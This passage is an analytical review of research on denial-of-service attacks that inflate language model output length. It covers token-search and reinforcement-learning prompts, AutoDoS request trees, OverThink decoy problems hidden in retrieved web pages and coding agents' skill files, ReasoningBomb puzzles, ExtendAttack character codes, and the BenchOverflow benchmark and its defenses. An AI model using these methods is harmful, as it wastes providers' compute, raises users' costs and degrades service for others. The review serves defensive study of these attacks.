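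Manu and colleagues trained the network against LLaMA-2-7B only, then tested it 1,000 times on each of four models:

| Model | Mean OGF without attack | Mean OGF with RL-GOAL | Mean length without attack | Mean length with RL-GOAL | Stalls with RL-GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.36 | 2.04 | 1,477 | 8,342 | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 0.09 | 0.50 | 369 | 2,055 | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.66 | 2.70 | 2,687 | 11,061 | 46.0% |
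| Pythia 6.9B | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1,671 | 3,113 | 0.3% |

These results are much stronger than EOGen's, and a control experiment supports them. When the team replaced the trained network with one that picked tokens at random, LLaMA-2-7B still produced 3,708 tokens on average, about 2.5 times as many as without an attack. But only 0.4% of outputs stalled, compared with 28.7% with the trained network. So training accounts for nearly all the stalls, although random tokens alone explain part of the extra length.

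LLaMA-2-13B-Chat never stalled under the attack and almost never filled its window twice, but its outputs still became 5.6 times as long, the same factor as on LLaMA-2-7B. An operator would avoid endless outputs but still pay for several times as many tokens. The model's partial resistance may be specific to this attack, because Geiping and colleagues used white-box access to make another LLaMA-2 chat model write thousands of tokens.

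All the models in these experiments had at most 13 billion parameters and windows of at most 4,096 tokens. Manu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test frontier models, so the stall rates can't be applied to current commercial services.

### Whether the search needs strange characters

EOGen uses only English words, and RL-GOAL allows any token made mostly of ordinary letters, digits and punctuation. Their results on Phi-3 show that an attack can delay the end token without invisible characters, emoji or rare scripts. The prompts still look odd because the words don't form sentences.

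In another experiment, the team let EOGen use nearly the whole vocabulary on LLaMA-2-7B:

| Search | Generations | Mean OGF | Reached OGF 1 | Reached OGF 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English words only | 500 | 0.47 | 17.4% | 4.5% |
| Nearly all tokens | 200 | 0.59 | 29.3% | 2.8% |
| English words, no penalty for prompt length | 101 | 0.36 | 12.9% | 2.2% |

The paper concludes that allowing all tokens substantially weakens the attack. That holds for the longest outputs, but the mean output length rose, even though this search ran for fewer generations. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether English words or unusual tokens work better.

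The paper also concludes from the last row that the penalty for prompt length helps the search. This is doubtful, because the penalty differs by only 8 points between the shortest and longest prompts, while each extra output token before the end token is worth 6. The lower result is more likely due to the much shorter search.

### Moving a prompt to another tokenizer

A search works on tokens, but most services accept only text. To use a prompt on a different model, the attacker has to decode the prompt's tokens into text, which the other model's tokenizer may encode as a different sequence.

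Suppose a search finds that the token sequence "card", "board" lowers h. Decoding it gives "cardboard", which another tokenizer may encode as a single token. The target model then reads one input vector that the search never tested, instead of the two it selected. This can happen even with the original tokenizer, because it always returns the canonical split. Geiping and colleagues mostly used plain ASCII tokens, partly because fewer of those sequences change when the tokenizer encodes them again.

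Transfer can also fail when the tokens stay the same, because the models' weights differ. Dong and colleagues tested transfer only between closely related models. Koala and Vicuna are both fine-tuned versions of LLaMA and share its tokenizer. Engorgio prompts optimized on Koala made it hit the length limit every time. Prompts optimized on Vicuna made Koala hit the limit 96% of the time, but those optimized on LLaMA-7B did so only 21% of the time. Since the tokenizer is the same, these differences must come mainly from the models' weights.

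RL-GOAL is a better test because its network writes LLaMA tokens, which the team decoded and re-encoded for other models. The largest effect was on Phi-3, but Phi-3-mini uses Llama 2's tokenizer with some added special tokens, so ordinary text splits the same way. The attack was weakest on Pythia, which has a different tokenizer. Outputs became only 1.9 times as long, and stalls fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. Damage to the prompt from re-encoding could explain this, but Pythia also differs from LLaMA in its training data and weights, and results from one model aren't enough to separate these causes. The LoopLLM suffixes, optimized on Llama models, still worked on commercial models from other developers, so a change of tokenizer does not always defeat an attack.

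Testing every candidate prompt on the target model avoids the problem. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents a 20-token prompt as a short list of numbers. A fixed random matrix expands the list into 20 input vectors, and the method replaces each vector with the closest token from a public model's vocabulary. It sends the resulting text to the target, measures the output length and adjusts the numbers to favor longer outputs. The public vocabulary doesn't need to match the target's, because the measured length already reflects how the target tokenizes the text.

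They ran this search on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a cap of 4,096 output tokens. ThinkTrap generally produced the longest outputs, and its advantage was greatest when the search had a small token budget. On Llama 3.2, however, sponge examples did better with a very small budget. The largest budget was 100,000 tokens, which cost about $1 at Gemini's output price. By comparison, EOGen's 10,000 outputs would total about 17 million tokens if they were as long as LLaMA-2-7B's continuations of random words.

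ThinkTrap reports that five attack requests per minute could raise response times on the researchers' own server up to 100-fold. The attack failed on Llama 2, more likely because of the limits of a black-box search than because such early models cannot write long outputs, as the paper suggests. Geiping and colleagues got a mean of 6,019 tokens from LLaMA-2 chat.

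## Long outputs obtained through style, scope and reasoning tasks

An attacker can also get a long output with ordinary words by asking for a large amount of work, because the stopping probability h stays low until the work is done.

### Why ordinary words are enough

Developers train chat models to follow instructions and answer every part of a question. After this training, the model is unlikely to produce the end token until it has dealt with the last part, so the length of the response depends on the number of parts. If a prompt contains 40 questions and the model gives each an answer of ordinary length, say 400 tokens, the response has 16,000 tokens, just under GPT-4o's cap of 16,384.

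A one-sentence prompt can request a paragraph on every country without listing them, which requires almost 200 paragraphs. Each layer of detail multiplies the amount the model has to write. If the prompt also asks for three aspects of each country and two examples of each aspect, the model has to write more than 1,100 examples.

Other tasks, such as writing a story or role-playing a conversation, have no set endpoint, so when the model stops depends on the prompt and on the lengths it learned in training. If a model has a 20% chance of ending a story after each scene, the average story has five scenes. If the prompt asks for a new complication in every scene and that chance drops to 2%, the average rises to 50.

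Simply asking for a long text is less effective. *Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested the plain requests that Gao and colleagues had used before poisoning their models. GPT-4o wrote an average of 1,195 tokens when asked for a long text and 168 when asked to repeat something many times.

### AutoDoS

*Crabs* introduces AutoDoS, a black-box attack that expands a simple question into a very large request. It works in three stages:

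1. GPT-4o splits a broad question into sub-questions, removes overlaps and divides the rest further. The resulting tree of questions goes into a single prompt.
2. Another model writes instructions to accompany the questions. A target model answers, a judge model summarizes the answer, and the instructions are revised to fill the gaps. This continues until the answer covers more than 95% of the sub-questions or reaches the output cap.
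3. The final prompt states a modest total length but also demands a detailed answer to every sub-question. The researchers call this contradiction the "Length Trojan".

AutoDoS reached the output cap on all 11 models tested: 16,384 tokens on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, 4,096 on two Gemma models and 8,192 on the others. These outputs count as stalls, although the models were still answering the questions when they reached the cap. Without its tree of questions, the attack was about one-fifth as effective.

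The length stated in the prompt strongly affects how much some models write. GPT-4o wrote 16,384 tokens when the stated length was 400, but only 10 when it was 1,600. Zhang and colleagues propose that safety mechanisms estimate the output length in advance and block requests that look too large. The experiment doesn't show that such a mechanism exists, and Llama 3.1 8B reached its output cap at every stated length.

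The best-known result is a 251-fold increase in latency for Ministral 8B on a small simulated server with two RTX 4090 graphics cards. The increase was about 105-fold for Qwen and Llama and 20-fold for Gemma. These latency figures are the inverse of throughput, so they measure how many fewer requests the server completed, not how much longer each user waited. Users' average total time rose 18-fold, from 15.4 to 277.2 seconds.

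AutoDoS requests also used more memory than normal ones. Eight simultaneous AutoDoS requests crashed the server, while 64 normal ones used only 45% of its memory. In a separate comparison of individual requests, AutoDoS requests took more than five times as long as normal ones on average, and 20 to 50 times as long on GPT-4o.

### Decoy problems and hidden reasoning

Reasoning models offer another way to increase length, because their reasoning counts as output. Providers often hide it but charge for it:

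output tokens = reasoning tokens + visible tokens

An attack can make an output many times longer while the user sees a normal answer. The attack in *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) hides a decoy problem in a web page or other document that an application retrieves. When the user asks an ordinary question, the model solves the decoy before answering. The attacker needs no access to the user's prompt.

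A decoy can work well without being hard for people. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on Sudoku puzzles, compared with 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers suggest that models spend longest on tasks with many small steps they can check, because each check may send them back to an earlier step. The decoys were mainly Markov decision processes, which are planning problems where each action leads to new states and rewards.

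A language model then writes variations of the decoy, and the search keeps those that produce the most reasoning. Models tend to ignore the decoy if the answer doesn't depend on it, so the inserted text also makes the decoy's result determine a small part of the answer, such as one word.

The table shows the results for three models on two sets of factual questions. FreshQA questions came with long web articles, and SQuAD questions with short passages:

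| Model | Questions | Reasoning tokens, clean | Reasoning tokens, decoy | Increase | Visible tokens, clean | Visible tokens, decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13× | 70 | 70 |
| o1 | SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46× | 30 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | FreshQA | 560 | 3,610 | 6× | 40 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | SQuAD | 150 | 2,940 | 20× | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 | FreshQA | 450 | 5,820 | 13× | 70 | 90 |
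| Gemini 2.5 | SQuAD | 160 | 6,120 | 39× | 20 | 40 |

Accuracy changed by at most four percentage points in these tests. At $10 per million output tokens, the output for a FreshQA question on GPT-5 would cost 3.65 cents instead of 0.6 cents.

The 46-fold increase on SQuAD measures reasoning tokens, although it is often described as a slowdown. It is larger than the increase on FreshQA mainly because o1 needed far less reasoning for the clean SQuAD questions. The decoy added similar numbers of reasoning tokens on both datasets, about 7,300 on SQuAD and 6,600 on FreshQA. In a smaller test of whether decoys transfer between models, a decoy developed on o1 increased o1's reasoning 18-fold and DeepSeek-R1's 12-fold.

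In a 2026 revision, Kumar and colleagues added newer models. Claude Fable 5 wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. The comparison doesn't give Fable 5's normal length, so it may reason more about everything. The evidence is clearer for OpenAI's models. GPT-5 and the older o3-mini both used about 560 reasoning tokens on clean FreshQA questions, but with the decoy, GPT-5 used 3,610 and o3-mini used 2,180.

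The team also hid decoys in files that coding agents read. The most effective place was a skill file, which contains instructions for a type of task:

| Agent | Reasoning tokens, clean | Reasoning tokens, decoy | Other output tokens, clean | Other output tokens, decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 186 | 795 | 2,657 | 9,929 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 225 | 622 | 2,495 | 10,545 |
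| OpenCode with Kimi K2.6 | 722 | 9,175 | 182 | 389 |

All the resulting programs passed their tests. In Codex and Claude Code, most of the added tokens were outside the reasoning, because the agents wrote extra files to solve the decoy.

### A model trained to write puzzles

In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short puzzles that other models reason about for a long time. The attacker submits the puzzles directly to those models.

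Testing every puzzle on the target would make the training slower as the puzzles improved. In one series of seven prompts, the time per test rose from 23 to 191 seconds. The researchers instead trained a small network to predict the length of the reasoning from a model's internal state after it has read the puzzle, before it writes anything. The reward for a puzzle is:

reward = (log(1 + n) − 6) / 2 + diversity

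Here n is the predicted number of reasoning tokens. Doubling n adds about 0.35 whenever n is large. The diversity term favors puzzles that differ from one another, because without it the model wrote almost the same puzzle every time. On new puzzles, predicted and actual lengths had a correlation of 0.56, so the predictions were inexact but good enough to rank most pairs correctly.

When puzzles were limited to 256 tokens, the answers averaged 18,759 tokens across ten models. Much of this effect required no special training. Answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, averaged 11,926 tokens, and answers to puzzles that the untrained Qwen3-8B wrote in its non-thinking mode averaged 13,904. Training therefore made answers 35% longer than those to the untrained model's puzzles.

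Liu and colleagues also ran AutoDoS, which makes it possible to compare a broad request with a reasoning task on the same models. The visible counts below are the total output minus the reasoning:

| Model | AutoDoS, visible | AutoDoS, reasoning | ReasoningBomb, visible | ReasoningBomb, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,699 | 500 | 1,411 | 20,127 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,665 | 812 | 1,299 | 22,725 |
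| GPT-5 | 7,116 | 1,344 | 112 | 6,671 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16,534 | 2,150 | 1,091 | 20,555 |

AutoDoS lengthens the answer by requesting many explanations that are easy to plan, while a puzzle lengthens the reasoning before a short answer. On GPT-5, AutoDoS produced more output overall than the puzzles, so attacks on reasoning do not always produce the longest outputs. However, AutoDoS prompts were also much longer, at about 5,200 tokens compared with 180 for the puzzles.

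The instructions for writing puzzles allow unsolvable ones and suggest including subtle contradictions, so some of the long outputs may be closer to doom looping than to steady progress on a large task. On Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, the version with a 128-token limit produced outputs averaging 32,530 tokens under a cap of 32,768, so nearly every output must have reached the cap or come close to it.

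In a server simulation with the same cap, puzzles made up 10% of the requests but took 64.3% of the computing time. The number of ordinary requests completed per minute fell from 8.52 to 4.28. The simulated server handled one request at a time, so the result doesn't directly apply to modern servers that process many at once.

An attack's effect also depends on the setting. When Kumar and colleagues tested ReasoningBomb on o1, it increased reasoning only from about 920 to 1,100 tokens, while OverThink increased it to 13,500. Their study concerns text retrieved to answer another question, whereas ReasoningBomb's puzzles are designed to be the question itself.

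ThinkTrap, the black-box search for 20-token prompts, falls between token search and reasoning attacks. Li and colleagues did not count reasoning tokens separately, but their transfer tests suggest that training on reasoning makes models more vulnerable. Prompts developed on a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs often produced more than 4,096 tokens from other models trained on the same data. They produced fewer than 800 tokens from other Llama models.

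### Coded characters as a borderline case

ExtendAttack looks like an attack on the tokenizer. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ExtendAttack*, replace some of a prompt's characters with numeric codes and add a note explaining how to decode them. Each code is the character's number in ASCII, a standard character encoding, written in a randomly chosen base. The letter "a", for example, has the number 97, which is 76 in base 13:

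7 × 13 + 6 = 97

A code takes more tokens than the letter it replaces, so the prompt becomes longer. The output grows because the model works through the conversions before it starts the task, not because the final answer needs to contain codes.

The researchers compared ExtendAttack with OverThink's decoy on programming tasks. The table gives mean output lengths, including reasoning, with the share of correct answers in parentheses:

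| Model and benchmark | Normal prompt | OverThink | ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, HumanEval | 757 (98%) | 787 (99%) | 1,928 (98%) |
| o3-mini, HumanEval | 822 (93%) | 9,096 (96%) | 3,039 (95%) |
| QwQ-32B, BigCodeBench | 4,181 (67%) | 12,511 (15%) | 8,532 (63%) |
| Qwen3-32B, BigCodeBench | 5,340 (65%) | 10,203 (15%) | 7,685 (63%) |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that OverThink either fails to lengthen the output or ruins the answers. Three of these rows fit that conclusion. On o3-mini, however, OverThink produced by far the longest outputs, and the answers were slightly better than normal. ExtendAttack had a more moderate effect and kept accuracy close to normal in all four cases.

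In one example, a model used 331 tokens to write a function that measures the length of a string. With a few coded characters in the prompt, it used 1,508 tokens to write identical code, so nearly all the added tokens must have come from the reasoning.

A test without the decoding note separates the effect of the codes from that of the work:

| Model | Normal prompt | Codes without the note | Codes with the note |
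|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 5,340 | 5,347 | 7,685 |
| QwQ-32B | 4,181 | 5,122 | 8,532 |

On Qwen3-32B, the codes alone added only seven tokens. The researchers suggest that without the note, models guess the missing letters from the rest of the word instead of calculating them. On QwQ-32B, the codes alone accounted for about a fifth of the increase, perhaps because the model still tried to decode some of them. A tokenizer that stored each code as a single token would shorten the prompt, but a model that followed the note would still have to convert the codes.

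## Tokenization and style compared on nine models

ExtendAttack worked mainly by giving the model more to do, although it looked like an attack on the tokenizer. The same question of whether tokenization or the task itself lengthens the output arises on a larger scale in the benchmark BenchOverflow, which runs prompts that rely on tokenization alongside prompts that rely on style and scope. Feiglin and colleagues at the security company DeepKeep released it in January 2026.

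### Nine kinds of request

The prompts use ordinary language, without jailbreaks or code. GPT-4o wrote them from a template that described one strategy at a time, with five to eight prompts that fit it and three or four near misses that didn't. Each strategy has more than 300 prompts:

| Strategy | What the prompt requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit forced length | A stated, very large amount | 1,200 trivia questions about space |
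| Tokenizer stress | Text that splits into many tokens | A historical document with invisible characters between its letters |
| Quote | A long public-domain text in full | Thomas Paine's *Common Sense* |
| Infinite generation | Text without an end | A poem that keeps alternating between two themes |
| Recursive details | A list with layers of detail for each item | 20 literary works with three interpretations each |
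| Change forms | An existing text in another format | The UN Charter as a musical score |
| Implicit large enumeration | Every member of a huge set | All 32-bit integers |
| Roleplay simulation | Scenes or conversations among characters | The survivors of a shipwreck |
| Stepwise explanation | Every step of a procedure | Adding up the integers from 1 to 1,000,000 |

The team took 100 prompts from each strategy and ran each one four times on nine models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B. For a benign baseline, they did the same with 100 prompts from OASST2, a public collection of conversations with assistants. This gave 4,000 outputs per model, each capped at 5,000 new tokens. The open models ran at a temperature of 1, and the three commercial ones used their providers' default settings. All nine models date from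 2024 and 2025, so the results do not cover the models of late 2026.

### How often outputs reached the cap

The main measure is the cap-saturation rate (CSR), the share of outputs that are longer than a threshold τ:

CSR@τ = (number of outputs longer than τ tokens) / (number of outputs)

The thresholds are 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens. No output can exceed the cap, so CSR@5k is in practice the share of outputs that reached it.

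Each rate is an estimate of P(L > τ), so two rates together give a rough average for the stopping probability between their thresholds:

h ≈ ln(CSR@3k / CSR@5k) / 2,000

If 50% of outputs pass 3,000 tokens and 45% reach 5,000, only a tenth of the outputs that pass 3,000 stop before 5,000. Over that stretch, h, the chance of stopping at each token, is about 1 in 19,000. If h were constant at 1 in 1,000, 37% of outputs would reach 1,000 tokens, 5% would reach 3,000 and 0.7% would reach 5,000.

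The benchmark prompts lengthened outputs on all nine models. Explicit length demands and tokenizer stress pushed outputs to the cap most often. Quotation, infinite generation and recursive details also produced many very long outputs, while changes of form, implicit enumeration and role-play had more moderate effects.

An online summary of the study by Feiglin and colleagues lists a few rates for individual models. With explicit length demands, 69% of Claude Sonnet's outputs reached the cap, compared with 63% of GPT-5's and 39.8% of Llama 3.2 3B's. With tokenizer stress, 75.5% of GPT-5's outputs passed 3,000 tokens, compared with 51.5% of Qwen3 8B's and 38.8% of Gemini's. These figures are second-hand and use a different threshold for each strategy, so they don't show which was stronger.

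Small differences between models also mean little, because the margin of error on a rate near 60% is closer to 10 percentage points than to 5. The 400 outputs come from four runs of each of 100 prompts, and runs of the same prompt tend to have similar lengths, so the sample is closer to 100 independent outputs. The margin would be about 5 points if all 400 were independent.

According to the paper, benign prompts rarely passed any of the thresholds. That can't be true of GPT-5, whose benign answers averaged 1,933 tokens. Since none could exceed 5,000, the share that passed 1,000 must have been at least:

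(1,933 − 1,000) / (5,000 − 1,000) ≈ 23%

Hidden reasoning may explain this. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, and the study used the token counts that providers reported, which normally include reasoning. The study doesn't separate reasoning from visible text. Each model's count also comes from its own tokenizer, so the counts aren't fully comparable.

### Refusals that run long

Another model, GPT-5 mini, labeled each output as a refusal or not. Averaging the refusal rates over the nine models gives this ranking:

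| Strategy | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit large enumeration | 76% | 45% (Llama 3.2 3B) | 92.8% (Gemma 2 9B) |
| Quote | 42% | 5% (GPT-5) | 80.5% (Claude Sonnet) |
| Explicit forced length | 40% | 10% (GPT-5) | 82% (Qwen3 4B) |
| Change forms | 32% | 6% (GPT-5) | 69.5% (Gemma 2 9B) |
| Tokenizer stress | 29% | 6.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 61% (Gemma 2 9B) |
| Recursive details | 6% | 0% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 24.3% (Gemma 2 9B) |
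| Infinite generation | 6% | 1% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 10% (GPT-5) |
| Stepwise explanation | 3% | 0% (Llama 3.2 3B) | 9.8% (Gemma 2 9B) |
| Roleplay simulation | 0.4% | 0% (four models) | 1.3% (Qwen3 8B) |
| Benign baseline | 3% | 1% (two models) | 5% (Gemma 2 9B) |

Models refuse impossible requests, such as writing out all 4.3 billion 32-bit integers, far more readily than open-ended ones. A role-play, for example, has no required length, so there are no grounds for refusal.

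Refusals were not always short. On explicit length demands and tokenizer stress, the judge labeled as refusals some outputs from GPT-5, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and both Llama models that were close to the cap. In some outputs, the model apologized that the full text would be too long, promised a short version and then wrote several thousand tokens. Refusals of implicit enumeration were usually brief, often under 1,000 tokens.

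The definition of a refusal explains some of these cases. Under the judge's instructions, refusals also include partial answers that avoid the main task, such as a formula instead of a full list. A model that writes 600 of 2,000 requested questions and declines to write the rest could therefore count as refusing, even though most of its output is what the user requested.

Feiglin and colleagues suggest that the models differ because developers reward different things in training. They contrast Gemma 2's frequent refusals with GPT-5's compliance, and note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models sometimes favor long answers that users can apply directly. The study didn't test this explanation.

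### Which models respond alike

Repeated runs of the same prompt generally gave outputs of similar length. Lengths varied little on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Qwen3 4B and both Gemma models, but differed by more than 1,000 tokens between runs for a notable share of prompts on Gemini, Qwen3 8B and both Llama models. The 5,000-token cap hides some variation, because runs that would have ended at 6,000 and 60,000 tokens both count as 5,000.

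The team also correlated output lengths between models. A correlation of 100% means that the lengths rise and fall together exactly from prompt to prompt, and 0% means that they have no linear relationship:

| Models | Correlation | Same tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B | up to 69–71% | yes |
| Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 4B | 36–40% | yes |
| Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B | 23% | no |
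| GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet with several other families | 51–54% | no |

The task seems to matter more than the tokenizer in determining which prompts lead to long outputs. If the tokenizer largely determined this, models that share one should agree the most. The Llama models fit this pattern, but the two Qwen models agree less with each other than GPT-5 and Claude do with models from other developers. The task's larger role is unsurprising for the benchmark as a whole, since eight of its nine strategies don't target the tokenizer.

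Agreement also depended on the strategy. It was relatively high for role-play and stepwise explanation and much weaker for infinite generation. For explicit length demands, output lengths on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B were even negatively correlated. Larger demands may lead Llama to write more but Qwen to decline, since Llama refused 12% of these prompts and Qwen refused 82%.

### The conciseness reminder

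Feiglin and colleagues tested one defense, a fixed sentence that asks for "a concise, precise response without unnecessary elaboration". The paper describes the sentence as prepended to the user's prompt, but its formula puts it at the end:

p′ = p ∥ r

Here p is the prompt, r is the reminder and ∥ joins the two. The reminder's position could affect the result, because a reminder at the end is the last text the model processes before it answers. A replication should test both positions.

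The reminder shortened outputs on all nine models. It worked best on role-play, infinite generation and parts of recursive details, and less well on tokenizer stress. Outputs still sometimes included an apology that a full answer would be too long, but they no longer ran on for thousands of tokens. The two published abstracts differ on how general the effect is. According to one, saturation fell for all strategies on most models. According to the other, which Feiglin and colleagues published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, it fell only for "several strategies".

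The researchers attribute the resistance of tokenizer stress to tokenization itself, but the reason may be simpler. A story can have five scenes or 50, so the model can shorten it and still fulfill the request. A numbered list or an exact copy has fixed content, so the model can shorten it only by leaving part of the task undone.

On benign prompts, the reminder also reduced the quality of the answers. GPT-5 mini again acted as judge and scored each answer as full, partial or no answer:

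| Model | Mean tokens, no reminder | Mean tokens, reminder | Reduction | Full answers, no reminder | Full answers, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,933 | 1,365 | 29% | 93.2% | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 310 | 112 | 64% | 90.2% | 76.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 454 | 148 | 67% | 64.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 465 | 150 | 68% | 62.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 453 | 146 | 68% | 62.0% | 47.5% |
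| Qwen3 4B | 796 | 108 | 86% | 88.5% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,301 | 152 | 88% | 85.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 | 51 | 92% | 93.2% | 54.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 950 | 70 | 93% | 78.2% | 32.8% |

Models whose answers shrank more also lost more full answers. The share of full answers fell by 11 to 16 percentage points on the four models whose answers shrank by 64 to 68%, and by 34 to 45 points on the four whose answers shrank by more than 85%. Most of the lost full answers became partial ones, and the share of non-answers rose by less than two points on every model.

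GPT-5 is the exception, with a small reduction and no loss. Hidden reasoning could explain this too, because asking for a concise response may leave the reasoning mostly unchanged. For example, if 1,200 tokens of each count were reasoning, the visible answer would have shrunk by 77%, from 733 tokens to 165.

The quality scores need some caution because the judge's published prompt has a place for the answer but none for the user's request. If the team used the prompt exactly as printed, the judge scored the answers without seeing what the user had asked. However, human reviewers checked 100 samples and largely agreed with the judge.

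Adjusting the end token directly may reduce quality less than a reminder does. *Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes the end token's score according to the length so far and the model's uncertainty, with rules that prevent the model from stopping inside an unfinished structure. Across three open models and 330 questions, this cut the number of tokens by 47.6% and lowered the average quality score from 8.42 to 8.04 out of 10. Truncating answers to the same length gave a score of 6.46. The questions and scoring differ from BenchOverflow's, so the results are not directly comparable.

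### What tokenizer stress measures

The paper defines tokenizer stress by inputs such as emoji sequences and combining marks, but the four examples it prints are plain English prompts that ask for unusual output. Not all of them depend on the tokenizer.

One example asks for the numbers from 1 to 10,000 in words. Without "and", and with the parts of hyphenated numbers counted separately, the length works out as follows:

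- 1 to 99: 171 words
- 1 to 999: 171 + 9 × (100 × 2 + 171) = 3,510 words
- 1 to 9,999: 3,510 + 9 × (1,000 × 2 + 3,510) = 53,100 words
- 1 to 10,000: 53,100 + 2 = 53,102 words

Most common tokenizers never merge text across word boundaries (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *TokSuite*), so each word takes at least one token. The complete answer is therefore more than ten times as long as the cap allows. Even if commas and line breaks took no tokens, the output would hit the cap just before the count reached 1,300. Writing the numbers in digits would still exceed the cap, because 10,000 numbers need at least 10,000 tokens. This prompt is really an explicit length demand, and it asks for more than the 1,000 to 2,000 items in that strategy's own examples.

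Another example, in which the model must reproduce the Declaration of Independence with invisible characters between the letters, does depend on tokenization. The Declaration has about 1,300 words, so a plain copy fits well within the 5,000-token cap. If each five-letter word becomes nine tokens, the altered copy needs about 11,700 tokens and hits the cap.

The other two examples set no length. One asks for a line of emoji linked by zero-width joiners. Twenty emoji and 19 joiners take at most 137 tokens, at one token per byte, so the output would be long only if the model kept going when nothing in the request called for it. The other asks for text with invisible modifiers around every letter.

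The high saturation rate for tokenizer stress therefore combines at least two effects, and it doesn't show how much of it is due to tokenization. Feiglin and colleagues have released all the prompts, so other researchers could sort them by mechanism and compare the rates.

### Separating the two effects

A cleaner experiment would start from the fact that output length is a product:

L = C × r

C is the number of visible characters, and r is the number of tokens per visible character. A large scope raises C, and token inflation raises r. The experiment would vary the two independently, for instance by having a model copy a short or a long passage, either plain or with invisible characters between the letters. If every word has five letters and takes one token when plain, the expected lengths are:

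| Passage | Plain | With invisible characters |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 200 tokens | 1,800 tokens |
| 2,000 words | 2,000 tokens | 18,000 tokens |

Only the long altered passage would reach BenchOverflow's cap, so CSR@5k would be 100% for that passage and 0% for the other three. These scores would not show that inflation multiplies the length by nine and scope multiplies it by ten. The cap should therefore be well above 18,000 tokens. The researchers would also need to record whether each output ended normally and whether the copy was accurate. A model that drops the invisible characters produces a short output for reasons unrelated to its stopping mechanism, and one that falls into a loop produces a long output that neither inflation nor scope caused.

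Recounting existing outputs would be an easier first step. *TokLens*, a toolkit by Chiu (2026), measures tokens per word and characters per token, among other quantities. Feiglin and colleagues kept the text of every output, so they could calculate r for each strategy without running the models again. If r were about the same for tokenizer stress as for the benign baseline, scope would explain the extra length. For outputs that reached the cap, however, a recount can't show how long they would have become without it.

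Comparing existing models can't fully isolate the tokenizer's effect, since the models also differ in size and training. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers. These include the tokenizers of Llama 3.2, Qwen3, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o, and one that reads plain bytes. The models share their architecture, starting weights and data sources, and each has about a billion parameters apart from its token vectors.

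Invisible characters would turn a five-letter word from one token into nine on a typical tokenizer, a ninefold inflation. On plain bytes, the word would go from five tokens to 17, a 3.4-fold inflation, because each invisible character takes three bytes. If token inflation is the only effect, these models should write the same visible text and differ only in these ratios. A change in the amount of visible text would mean that tokenization also affects when a model stops.

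The 14 models are base models, so researchers would first have to fine-tune all of them on the same instructions to use them for this purpose. They were also trained on the same number of tokens but different amounts of text. The byte model was trained on about 100 gigabytes and the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer on 471, which could itself affect how well they follow a request. Altıntaş and colleagues measured accuracy on altered questions, not output length.

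### What an attacker would choose

An attacker needs only a text box to send a plain request for a large amount of work. The same is true of BenchOverflow's tokenizer-stress prompts, because they describe the unusual output in ordinary words. Attacks that search for token sequences need more access. *Engorgio* requires the model's weights, according to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, and the black-box methods of Manu and colleagues require a known tokenizer. Miao and colleagues argue that access to weights is realistic because many services run open models. As with OverThink's decoys, the attacker need not be the user. For example, an untrustworthy company that resells API access could insert the prompt.

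Cost does little to prevent these attacks. ThinkTrap, a search by Li and colleagues that needs only the output length, found a prompt that reached 4,096 tokens for about 2 cents on DeepSeek-R1 and 10 cents on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search was also more reliable than the plain requests Li and colleagues tested, which were broad questions written by GPT-4o, with and without a request for a longer explanation. These worked moderately well on some models but poorly on others, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2. Unlike BenchOverflow's strongest prompts, they did not demand a specific large amount, so the comparison provides little evidence about prompts that do.

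Plain requests clearly transfer better between models. BenchOverflow used the same prompts on nine models from five developers, and they lengthened outputs on every model. ThinkTrap prompts developed on one model mostly produced fewer than 800 tokens on four unrelated ones, including Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Nemo. Token inflation transfers less reliably because it depends on the model's vocabulary. Chiu reports that GPT-2's tokenizer used 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English, while those of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 used less than four times as many. The GPT-2 figure may be inflated because Japanese has no spaces between words, so the result depends on how the toolkit counts them.

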